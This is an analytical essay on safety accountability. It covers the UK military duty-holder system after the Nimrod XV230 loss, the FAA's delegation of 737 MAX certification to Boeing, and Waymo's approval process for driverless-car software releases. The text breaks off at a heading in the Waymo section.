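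Haddon-Cave also thought the ministry had diluted its senior airworthiness posts. A powerful chief engineer's responsibilities had passed to people with many other duties, so fewer senior engineers had the time and standing to question a project team's judgement. The Nimrod team leader had been delegated airworthiness authority in writing, but in Haddon-Cave's account he left the most important safety task of those years to subordinates, and it ended up with a manager who lacked the experience to do it.

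That task was the aircraft's *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Military safety cases had been required only since 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, compiled the Nimrod's, and the project team had to decide whether to accept it. The work gave engineers their best chance to notice that fuel could reach the hot pipe. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved, and the project team accepted the work without understanding how much remained to be done, a result Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

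His evidence better explains why the ministry missed the danger than how the danger arose. Engineers had installed the pipe and the refuelling equipment long before 1998, under the older functional structure, and had not recognised the hazard then either. The reorganisations weakened a check that should later have caught this mistake.

Some critics also dispute when the decline in airworthiness began. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, traces it to a policy of January 1988 and argues that Haddon-Cave disregarded audits from the following decade. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, refers to three consecutive 28% cuts to the direct airworthiness budget from 1991. The site campaigns against the Review's conclusions, so its figures need independent confirmation. If they are right, lack of money was weakening airworthiness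 before the ministry changed its reporting lines, and another reorganisation could repair only part of the damage.

### A regulator that does not run the aircraft

The Ministry of Defence apologised in 2009 and promised a full response. In April 2010 it created the Military Aviation Authority to write and enforce aviation safety rules and audit compliance, while other parts of the ministry went on buying and operating aircraft. Haddon-Cave praised the speed and thoroughness of the ministry's plan before anyone could see how it worked.

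The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), quickly set out who would be responsible for risk. Its *Withdrawn MAA Regulatory Instructions (RI) reference table* lists an instruction on "duty holders" with a 2010 number, and two with 2011 numbers, on risk management and delegated airworthiness authority. Permanent rules later replaced all three.

In April 2015, the ministry placed the aviation regulator inside a new Defence Safety Authority. The authority's *Annual Assurance Report* (2018) lists aviation as one of six regulated fields, alongside land, maritime, explosives, fire and nuclear safety. The authority also investigates accidents.

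The regulator is independent of the people who deliver military output, but it is part of the Ministry of Defence. Its director general leads it on behalf of the Defence Secretary and works through the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant. Under the ministry's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), if another part of the ministry objects to a proposed rule, the dispute goes to the Permanent Secretary and then, if necessary, to ministers. The regulator handles waivers and exemptions from its own rules, so a squadron short of aircraft cannot exempt itself from a rule.

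### Three levels of duty holder

A *duty holder* is a named person legally accountable for risk to life from a military activity. Duty holders are responsible for the flying itself, whereas NASA gave its warrant holders authority over technical requirements. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* sets out how duty holders get their authority.

The head of each armed service is automatically its *senior duty holder* and must ensure that the service has a working system for managing air safety, with enough money and trained people. The service head personally appoints *operating duty holders*, two-star officers (equivalent to air vice-marshal) who own the safety case for each type of aircraft in their charge. The service head also appoints *delivery duty holders*, who usually command an air station and are accountable for the flying there.

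An appointment at either of the lower levels takes several steps:

- The service submits the candidate's name, terms of reference and evidence of competence to the regulator.
- The regulator checks that evidence before endorsing the appointment. Experience of supervising flying is essential, a requirement taken directly from Haddon-Cave's work.
- The candidate completes a course on air safety and formally accepts the responsibilities.

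Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)* (2024), a consultation draft of the rule on risk ownership, someone new to a post, such as a station commander, should also review every existing hazard that could credibly kill someone, rather than rely only on their predecessor's signature.

Duty holders answer to the Defence Secretary through the duty holders above them. This chain runs alongside the chain of command, and commanders must not direct duty holders on safety or try to influence them. One officer often belongs to both chains. A station commander who wants her squadrons ready may also be the person who has to ground them. The rules bar her superiors from pressuring her on safety, but she still has to manage the conflict between her two jobs.

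Each duty holder decides how much risk to accept, with advice from engineers and experienced pilots. To accept a risk, the duty holder must be satisfied that it meets two tests. It must be *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means that any further safety measure would take far more money, time or trouble than the reduction in risk would justify. It must also be *tolerable*, which means that people may be exposed to it only for a definite benefit in proportion to the danger, and under adequate controls. If the duty holder cannot show that a risk meets both tests, routine flying should stop.

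Engineers get their authority by a separate route. A senior holder of airworthiness authority delegates some of it to a named, qualified engineer in a letter that can be revoked. For each aircraft type, a Type Airworthiness Authority is responsible for the soundness of the design. The operating duty holder then decides whether to fly a particular task in an aircraft the engineers consider airworthy.

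The Military Aviation Authority has had to clarify the limits of duty holders' responsibility more than once. Its *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015) shifted their accountability towards safe operation because they had no authority over the standards of airworthiness and maintenance work done for them. Military Aviation Authority (2017) separated duty holders' responsibility for keeping individual aircraft airworthy from the Type Airworthiness Authority's responsibility for the design. Duty holders still answer for maintenance, but mainly through oversight when an accredited military organisation carries it out.

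RA 1020 contains no procedure for dismissing a duty holder. The service head appoints duty holders at the lower two levels by name, and so can presumably replace them. A duty holder who stays in post can still lose control of a decision when the risk rises to a level that someone more senior must own, when an operational commander takes over the decision in an emergency, or when the regulator stops the flying.

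### One hazard at each level

The regulator's 2024 draft ranks hazards by likelihood and severity. It uses a grid of four rows and four columns because Haddon-Cave recommended nothing larger, and because the regulator wanted people to use judgement instead of relying on elaborate scores. The draft gives each combination a risk level from low to very high, and the level determines who owns the risk:

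| Likelihood of the harm | Minor | Major | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: several times a year | Operating | Operating | Senior | Senior |
| Occasional: at least once a year | Delivery | Operating | Operating | Senior |
| Remote: at least once in ten years | Delivery | Delivery | Operating | Operating |
| Improbable: unlikely in ten years | Delivery | Delivery | Delivery | Operating |

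"Critical" covers one or two deaths among defence staff taking part in the activity. "Catastrophic" covers three or more such deaths, or the death of one member of the public. The lower categories cover injuries.

Suppose a two-person helicopter crew trains over an empty range, where it could collide with a small civilian drone. The worst credible outcome is the death of both crew members, which makes the hazard critical. The station's staff judge a fatal collision unlikely in ten years. The risk is therefore low, and the station commander owns it as delivery duty holder. She decides whether her precautions, such as keeping crews away from a popular drone-flying site, have reduced the risk far enough.

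Two years later, crews report many more drones. The staff now expect a fatal collision at least once in ten years, so the risk rises to medium and its owner becomes the operating duty holder, who may tell the station commander to continue managing the precautions but remains accountable. If the helicopter then begins to carry six soldiers, a crash could kill more than two people, so the hazard becomes catastrophic and the risk high, though the owner stays the same. If drone reports increase until the staff expect a fatal crash every year, ownership formally passes to the head of the service, though by then the lower duty holders should already have stopped routine flying.

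A duty holder also refers a risk upwards so that a more senior duty holder can see how it combines with others. Ten low risks at ten stations might all come from the same shortage of engineers, and no station commander could see that alone. The senior duty holder has to report back on what happened to the referred risk.

Some possible accidents could cause particular public concern, for example because they might kill many people or members of a vulnerable group. Under the draft, the head of the service should be responsible for such a risk and should inform the Defence Secretary before accepting it. The head of the Defence Safety Authority should be told at the same time.

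A risk's place on the grid determines who must judge whether it is acceptable, but the first estimate usually comes from people near the aircraft. If the station's staff had wrongly continued to describe the drone collision as improbable, the operating duty holder might never have learned of the risk. NASA had a similar weakness when managers decided that falling foam was not an in-flight anomaly. The British system makes the station commander responsible for the first estimate, but it still depends on her staff noticing that the facts have changed.

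The grid comes from a 2024 draft. The Military Aviation Authority adopted a revised rule later that year, made minor changes in 2025 and published the rule's tenth version as *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210* (2026). The ministry created the authority in a single restructuring, but the authority has since revised its rules in small steps, which has let it correct unclear responsibilities without rebuilding the whole organisation.

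### Money and emergencies

If the station commander wants equipment that detects drones and the organisation that controls the money refuses to buy it, she can formally record an objection in the budget process and the safety case. The objection stays visible, including to the regulator, until someone resolves it. A named official of at least two-star rank must take responsibility for overruling her. Even then, nobody can oblige her to accept the risk, and she should stop the training if she cannot show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

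The duty-holder system addresses a problem Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod team, where one overloaded post was responsible for both cost and airworthiness. Whoever cuts the funding must now sign for the consequences, and the duty holder can refuse to accept them. A refusal that stops training also carries risk, because crews lose their skills and may be less safe when they fly again.

Military operations need an exception to these limits. Suppose a commander overseas wants a helicopter to rescue wounded soldiers in weather worse than its duty holder has approved. The duty holder can assess the flight, accept the extra risk and widen the limits. If the duty holder refuses, the operational commander can order the flight anyway, but then becomes responsible for the risk and must justify the decision. In an urgent case, the commander can do so afterwards.

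The exception should be as short as possible, normally no more than 72 hours. If the two officers seriously disagree and there is time to consult, either the duty holder or the senior operational headquarters can take the dispute to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. The commander can therefore save the soldiers without making the emergency permission routine, provided people enforce the time limit.

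### Accountability, caution and paperwork

Personal liability could make duty holders too cautious. A station commander faces legal consequences if she approves a flight that kills someone, but probably not if she cancels one that would have gone well. She may also collect documents to defend herself in court, since only a court can settle whether a risk was as low as reasonably practicable. That would recreate the paper safety the new system was meant to end.

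There is stronger evidence of excessive paperwork than of excessive caution, because cancelled flights rarely lead to an inquiry. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) describes some of the Army's safety-critical governance as "overly checklist-driven". It also reports a tendency across defence to treat meetings, internal assurance and expressions of confidence as proof that a risk is under control. These findings cover much more than aviation, and the report does not attribute them to personal liability.

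Defenders of personal accountability can reply that a duty holder does not have to remove every risk, and that the emergency exception allows a commander to act when the benefit is great enough. The regulator also narrowed duty holders' responsibility in 2015 to match their powers more closely. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing bulky safety cases with shorter "risk cases", written mainly by the organisation itself and easy for its members to understand. An organisation can clearly record who accepted a risk without producing thousands of pages.

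The reply works only if duty holders can change the conditions they answer for. RA 1020 says that operating duty holders should have "all the levers necessary" to manage risk to life. But in parts of the RAF, the 2026 inspectors found that ageing buildings and equipment were limiting what duty holders could do, and that the outside organisations responsible for repairs had their own shortages. Duty holders can stop flights in response, but they cannot order another organisation to resurface a runway.

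The Nimrod case also shows that formally naming a responsible person is not enough to ensure sound safety decisions. The team leader had personal authority before the accident, but the work behind his decision passed to someone less able to judge it. The present rules improve on this by requiring operational experience, endorsement by the regulator and a fresh review of risks at each handover, but they cannot guarantee that a busy duty holder will question a reassuring summary.

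### Performance and another reorganisation

In the year to March 2026, the regulator used its power to stop flying when it halted all crewed flights at one unit after finding problems in the unit's operating environment and internal checks. It also ordered improvements to assurance at the level above. This shows that the regulator can overrule a local judgement, and that the duty holders' own system had failed to correct the problems first.

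The inspectors rated the RAF "moderate" for safety that year, the second highest of four ratings, and rated the Army, the Navy and the ministry's equipment organisation "limited", one step lower. They thought the RAF's aviation work comparatively strong but warned that shortages of engineers and experienced supervisors could reduce its rating. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2022 to March 2023* (2023) had already named the shortage of qualified people as one of its two greatest concerns. The shortage resembles the dilution that Haddon-Cave described, and assigning authority to the right posts will not cure it if the ministry cannot fill those posts with capable people.

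Accident inquiries across defence have repeatedly found inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to apply existing controls. During the year the ministry closed 124 recommendations and new investigations added 51, so the number still open fell from 467 to 394. Closing a recommendation does not prove that people have changed how they work, and the inspectors say that corrective actions are hard to sustain.

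Two service personnel died in confirmed safety-related incidents that year, slightly fewer than in each of the previous two years. These figures cover all military activity and are too small to show how well the aviation system works. The lack of another accident like XV230 is encouraging, but the RAF also removed that particular hazard when it retired its Nimrod patrol aircraft in March 2010 and its remaining Nimrods, which gathered signals intelligence, in 2011.

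The ministry is reorganising again. Its equipment organisation joined a larger group under a National Armaments Director in April 2025 and completed the move a year later. A new operating model for the whole ministry took effect on 1 April 2026. This time, officials assessed the effect on safety before the change, as nuclear operators must do before they restructure. The Defence Safety Authority welcomed that assessment but found that many of the new routes for escalating safety problems and funding fixes were still largely untested.

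The inspectors warned against changing duty holding without clear evidence and defined accountability. They argued that the existing arrangements had developed through experience, investigations and inquiries. Five days after their report came out in August 2026, the Ministry of Defence issued a new operating model covering only its safety function. It provides for an *executive duty holder* above the senior duty holder for specified high-risk activities. The version of RA 1020 still current in November 2025 had only three levels of duty holder, with the service heads at the top.

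The safety operating model also separates oversight from spending decisions. The Defence Safety Committee, which the Permanent Secretary chairs, can question senior leaders about a serious risk but cannot fund a remedy. Those leaders must pay for it from their own budgets or take the matter to the ministry's executive committee. This keeps responsibility with the people who control resources, but a warning may have to pass through several bodies before anyone funds a remedy. The inspectors had seen the Defence Safety Committee take little collective action on their previous annual report.

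## Boeing and the FAA: certification authority delegated to the manufacturer

Britain's Ministry of Defence separated its aviation regulator from the organisations that buy and fly military aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, is even more separate from the manufacturers it regulates, since it is a government agency and they are private companies. But it has long let the manufacturers' employees make many of its safety decisions.

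This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In each crash, false readings from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The FAA had approved the design in March 2017, relying heavily on findings by Boeing staff.

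### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA gives two main kinds of approval. A *type certificate* approves a design, while an *airworthiness certificate* confirms at the end of production that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer has to show that its design meets every applicable rule, and the FAA has to find that it does.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegates many of these findings because it has too few staff for the work and because manufacturers' engineers know their own products in more detail. The FAA has delegated work for more than fifty years, and has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. Regulators in other countries delegate too. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification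 activities for their own aircraft.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that the FAA commissioned to study the MAX's certification. Only 24 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who held delegated authority. Two technical staff covered each of Boeing's airliner programmes.

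The safety record under delegation looked excellent for years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when there were more than ten million commercial flights a year in US airspace. Nobody can say how much delegation contributed to this record, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed. The House committee believed that the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

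### Representing the regulator on the company's payroll

Under the current system, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA delegates certification authority to a company (the *ODA holder*), and a group of the company's employees (the *ODA unit*) exercises it. The FAA created the system in 2005, and Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Unit members approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts, and the unit can issue airworthiness certificates. Boeing's unit members mostly judge whether a design or an aircraft complies with a rule, whereas a British duty holder judges whether a risk is acceptable.

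While doing this work, a unit member represents the FAA and must act independently of Boeing. But during the MAX's development, Boeing chose the members with little FAA involvement, supervised them, and paid their salaries and benefits.

The FAA had previously appointed individual engineers, including company employees, and each had a regular contact at the agency. One engineer who worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the earlier appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The FAA can still remove someone who performs badly, but it seldom does, and the process is slow. In one case from the 1990s, more than three years passed between the FAA's first concerns and the end of the engineer's appointment.

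The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. It decides what to delegate on each project and can delegate more as the project goes on. For the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. These counts don't account for the size of each task, but the work the FAA first kept and later delegated included safety documents for the new flight-control software.

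After unit members use tests and inspections to establish that a product meets the rules, the FAA is supposed to review their work, focusing on the greatest risks, before it issues the certificate. In practice, its reviews often found only minor problems such as paperwork errors, as the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2015. The inspector general blamed poor guidance, tools and data for the FAA's failure to focus on serious risks.

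A member who worried about a design that technically complied had no obvious way to tell the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between members and the agency's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists received. Members could contact the FAA office directly only to understand an accepted method of showing compliance. The change saved the FAA time but also meant that Boeing usually decided which concerns reached the agency.

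### How MCAS got through

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some critical situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air.

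In 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to describe the MCAS software. The FAA was supposed to look harder at anything new, and an internal email warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Staff decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a Boeing employee with delegated authority approved this. Boeing later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the meeting record shows that the name was for internal use.

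Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft. The FAA had by then delegated the relevant certification work to Boeing. Boeing did not update the certification plans or tell the FAA's Boeing office about the redesign, and only part of the agency found out:

| Group | Its job | What it knew before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's Boeing oversight office | Supervising Boeing's delegated work | Did not know about the redesign |
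| FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle | Managing pilot training requirements | Did not know about the redesign; let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual |
| FAA's test pilots in Seattle | Checking the aircraft's handling in flight tests | Knew about the redesign but did not tell other FAA offices |
| Boeing staff with delegated authority | Making findings for the FAA | Several knew about troubling test results and did not pass them on |

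Nobody at the FAA was in charge of the 737 MAX's certification as a whole. The office responsible for training therefore agreed to remove MCAS from the manual while Boeing was making the system more powerful, and nobody who knew both facts connected them.

Engineers classify each possible failure by how dangerous its effects would be, and the classification determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It based this judgement on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

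Boeing had evidence against its assumption about response times. In a flight simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept the assumption. Several employees with delegated authority knew about the test, but between 2015 and 2018 none of them told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, another of these employees asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and the FAA did not hear about the concern. Boeing colleagues also dismissed a question about false sensor readings. On the Indonesian flight, a false reading set off MCAS more than twenty times.

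The Boeing employees who held authority delegated by the FAA noticed much of what later went wrong. They were close to the work and knew things the FAA didn't, which is the usual argument for delegation. But their authority was to rule on compliance, so once their colleagues had explained that the design complied, they had nothing further to decide.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists with full knowledge of MCAS would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls. That is plausible but hard to prove. The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign and did not raise an alarm, so the agency needed both the information and someone with the time and responsibility to consider what the change meant.

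After the crashes, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) began a series of reviews at the request of the Transportation Secretary and members of Congress. According to the Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes hindered* (2021), the OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had left the agency with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

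The House report is harsher, accusing Boeing of concealing information and the FAA of serving the industry it regulated. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it without Republican colleagues, and they may have been more inclined to blame a company and an agency than to examine hard trade-offs. But the two accounts agree that the FAA could approve a dangerous design without anyone clearly breaking the certification rules, which is the most important point for delegation.

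### Evidence of pressure

Boeing surveyed its staff with delegated authority in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House report elsewhere makes the stronger claim that the 39% had experienced undue pressure. Two senior managers on the MAX told investigators that they knew about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

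The survey cannot show how many approvals changed because of pressure. Respondents were also answering questions about their own employer, so some may have hesitated to answer frankly. Even so, these jobs required independence from Boeing, and more than a third of respondents saw a threat to it.

The FAA had earlier evidence of the problem from a group of enforcement cases, which Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle in December 2015. The House committee says the investigations had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests had represented the company's instead. The settlement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's unit from advocating for the company. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification tasks to that unit.

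FAA staff felt pressure too. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the non-profit MITRE Corporation invited all 7,147 members of the FAA's aviation safety organisation to complete a survey, interviewed 17 executives and labour leaders, and held 25 focus groups in six cities. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at a knife fight with foam weapons. Of the 1,814 people who completed the survey, 43% said the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. In the part of the organisation that certifies aircraft, 54% said so, and 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

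Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. Still, about 71% of respondents believed that their immediate manager supported safety. Respondents and interviewees placed most of the blame on senior leaders. The House committee found cases in which such leaders had overruled FAA experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables.

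### What changed after the crashes

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. Boeing kept its ODA and continued to make other findings for the agency. That year the company introduced Speak Up, a confidential system for employees to report concerns, and announced that all its engineers would report through the Chief Engineer instead of through separate business units.

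In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA the power to approve the people Boeing selects as unit members. This restored some of the control the agency had given up in 2005. Under the law, the FAA also had to pay more attention to how pilots respond to aircraft systems, and to require large manufacturers to run a *safety management system*, a company-wide process for finding hazards and checking that safeguards work. Congress also ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture and its delegated authority.

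In February 2021, the inspector general concluded that "much work remains" despite the early changes (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*). The inspector general doubted that the FAA's new oversight methods could identify the next serious risk at Boeing and made 14 recommendations, which the agency accepted.

Boeing moved the administration of its unit away from its design engineers and business units in 2021, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. That year the FAA also took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787, a larger Boeing airliner, because of production problems.

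### The 2024 panel and the door plug

The review that Congress ordered began in March 2023. Its panel included specialists from NASA and the FAA. Over the next year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys, and interviewed more than 250 people from Boeing and the FAA. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

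On 5 January 2024, while the panel was still working, a door plug (a cover for an unused exit) came off a MAX in flight. The FAA put inspectors on the assembly line and capped MAX production (American Machinist, *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*).

The failure showed the limits of the FAA's earlier response. The agency had been issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates itself since 2019, but its approval at the end of production had not kept a badly assembled aircraft out of service. An inspector at that stage is unlikely to find a mistake hidden behind the cabin wall. The Columbia board had similarly criticised safety bodies that act only at the end of a process.

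The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference with unit members less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some engineers in the unit officially had a new supervisor but still reported to the old one. Their company supervisors also took part in the annual audits of their delegated work.

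Some employees who reported possible interference said their managers began to treat them differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for. Many people did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous, as promised, and preferred to tell their managers, who did not always enter the concern into the company's safety system. In some cases, a manager might investigate a report from their own part of the organisation.

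When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well its steps to support the unit were working, the company supplied none. Product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022. The panel did credit Boeing with some improvements, including a programme in which trained employees taught safety principles to colleagues.

The panel also criticised the FAA. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the agency's own oversight team, without consulting either. If such agreements are common, protecting unit members from Boeing will not be enough, because Boeing can appeal to a friendlier manager at the FAA.

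The panel recommended that the FAA stop pressing unit members for information outside their authorised duties, which is in tension with the House committee's wish for members to talk to the FAA much more freely. Both are possible if members can volunteer concerns about a design to the FAA without being expected to report to it on suppliers and other company business. Boeing and the FAA would have to make that boundary clear to everyone involved.

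The panel made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA accepted them all in September 2024 in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The return of airworthiness certificates

In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. The agency then announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September (FAA, 2025). Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

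The FAA compared the two sets of weeks over eight months and found similar production quality in both, so it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The agency still inspects and audits production, and says its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of assembly.

Alternating weeks gave the FAA a direct comparison between its own work and Boeing's, which it had never had for MCAS. The test was limited because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching. The announcement also gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how similar the results were or how serious a difference the trial could have detected.

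Issuing airworthiness certificates also requires a different kind of judgement from the one that failed with MCAS. The issuer decides whether an aircraft matches an approved design and is safe to operate. Good results on that task are weak evidence of whether Boeing staff would now tell the FAA that a new design was dangerous. As of late 2026, Boeing has recovered its authority over finished MAX and 787 aircraft and holds a wider authorisation that runs until mid-2028.

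### Could the FAA do the work itself?

Critics of delegation point out that Boeing makes money when the FAA approves its aircraft, and that Boeing pays the people who give much of that approval. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff warned that trusting a company with so much at stake to make the right findings "contradicts human nature". They predicted that audits after approval would miss unsafe designs and that airlines would then need expensive repairs to aircraft already in service. The unions had an interest in more FAA jobs, but their warning was specific and came before the crashes.

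Supporters of delegation can argue that the FAA would have to hire many more engineers to replace Boeing's unit, which still had more than 1,000 members in 2024. It would not need one for each member, because members also have other duties, but the whole industry finds such engineers hard to hire. The panel reported that experienced staff were leaving both Boeing and the FAA, and that training a unit member took a long time. Engineers who moved to the agency would also see less of the daily design work that made their knowledge valuable.

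Taking back even one task, issuing certificates for finished aircraft, left the FAA's inspectors with less time to watch those aircraft being assembled. Assembly is probably where they would have had the best chance of catching a fault like the one in the door plug.

Government employees might also be influenced by Boeing. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service. FAA staff were running those tests directly, after two crashes and under intense public attention.

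Ending delegation entirely therefore looks expensive and less protective than it sounds. A better approach is for the FAA to delegate findings it understands well enough to check, and to keep the new and dangerous ones. The FAA had such a policy when it certified the MAX, but the policy failed because Boeing influenced how new MCAS appeared to be, and because making the software more powerful did not automatically send it back to the FAA's specialists.

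For delegation to work, a significant design change has to trigger a new decision about who reviews it. Unit members also need a direct way to report a danger that breaks no rule, without risking their pay or careers. The FAA needs enough experienced engineers to understand what unit members report, and managers who will back those engineers when Boeing objects. The 2020 law and Boeing's reorganisation partly met these needs, but in 2024 the panel still found weaknesses in the protection of unit members, in staffing and in the conduct of FAA managers.

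The FAA also has to be willing to withdraw authority before a fatal accident. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX only after two crashes, although it had known since at least 2015 that some of Boeing's representatives were not acting independently. It acted earlier with the 787, on evidence of poor production quality. The FAA can take back certification of finished aircraft fairly easily, because its own inspectors can issue the certificates while the factory keeps working. Taking back design approvals halfway through a new airliner's development would be much harder, because the FAA would need specialists who already understood the design.

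## Waymo: approving frequent software releases for driverless cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis and keeps rewriting the software that drives them. A new version may brake or yield differently from the last one, so Waymo must decide again whether its cars are safe enough. An airliner's manufacturer, by contrast, can build a design for years after the FAA approves it once. Waymo's decisions are easier to reverse than Boeing's because Waymo owns its whole fleet. It can monitor all its cars, limit where they drive and replace their software within weeks.

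Waymo employees have described the process in two papers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) was written when the cars had covered only 74,000 miles without a human driver. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account and offers it as a model for other companies. Both papers are Waymo's description of its own work, so they are better evidence of what it intends than of what it does in practice.

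### One release from start to finish

Suppose Waymo has written software that lets its cars drive in thicker fog. According to the 2020 account, this change needs a *readiness determination*, a formal decision that a particular version is ready for a particular use, both because the software is a new version and because it expands the *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions the system is built to handle. Major new hardware and new ways of operating, such as removing the human test driver, also need a readiness determination.

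Waymo sets its targets before it evaluates a release. Each evaluation method has a formal owner, an expert who proposes the target. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the proposals, and the Safety Board, the top tier, approves them. Setting the targets first makes it harder to lower the standard for a release that narrowly misses it.

The company then judges the release on twelve criteria. Six concern the driving itself:

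- avoiding collisions that other road users start
- the predicted crash rate
- stopping or getting stuck in the wrong place
- obeying traffic rules
- behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- situations that could cause severe injuries

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, testing against the written requirements, bug handling, the risks that remain after safeguards, and monitoring cars already on the road.

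*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo gathers evidence for the first criterion. Engineers assemble dangerous scenarios for the new conditions, run the candidate software through each one in simulation, and combine the results for collisions and serious injuries. One benchmark is a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. Waymo also uses real driving to predict the crash rate, including some by earlier versions of the software. The more the software has changed since those versions, the less useful their driving record is for predicting how the new one will perform.

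Each owner writes a report on the release and presents it to the more senior groups. The steering committee weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. In 2020 the board consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. The board does not combine the criteria into one score, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a whole deployment.

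The board also decides how to introduce the release. It can bar driving in the thickest fog, start with a few cars, or assign most of the miles to a city where fog is rare. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage. In a hypothetical case where reviewers expected one serious crash every 20 million miles, a cap of 2 million miles would hold the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1. If the estimate is wrong, the cap limits the harm and gives Waymo time to discover the error.

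Waymo's executives approve software releases, but engineers who work much more closely with the cars can take all or part of the fleet off the road once the software is in use. These engineers are on call day and night. A Field Safety Committee, with members from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams, also considers reports from employees, riders and the public and decides whether to act.

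### What Waymo leaves unsaid

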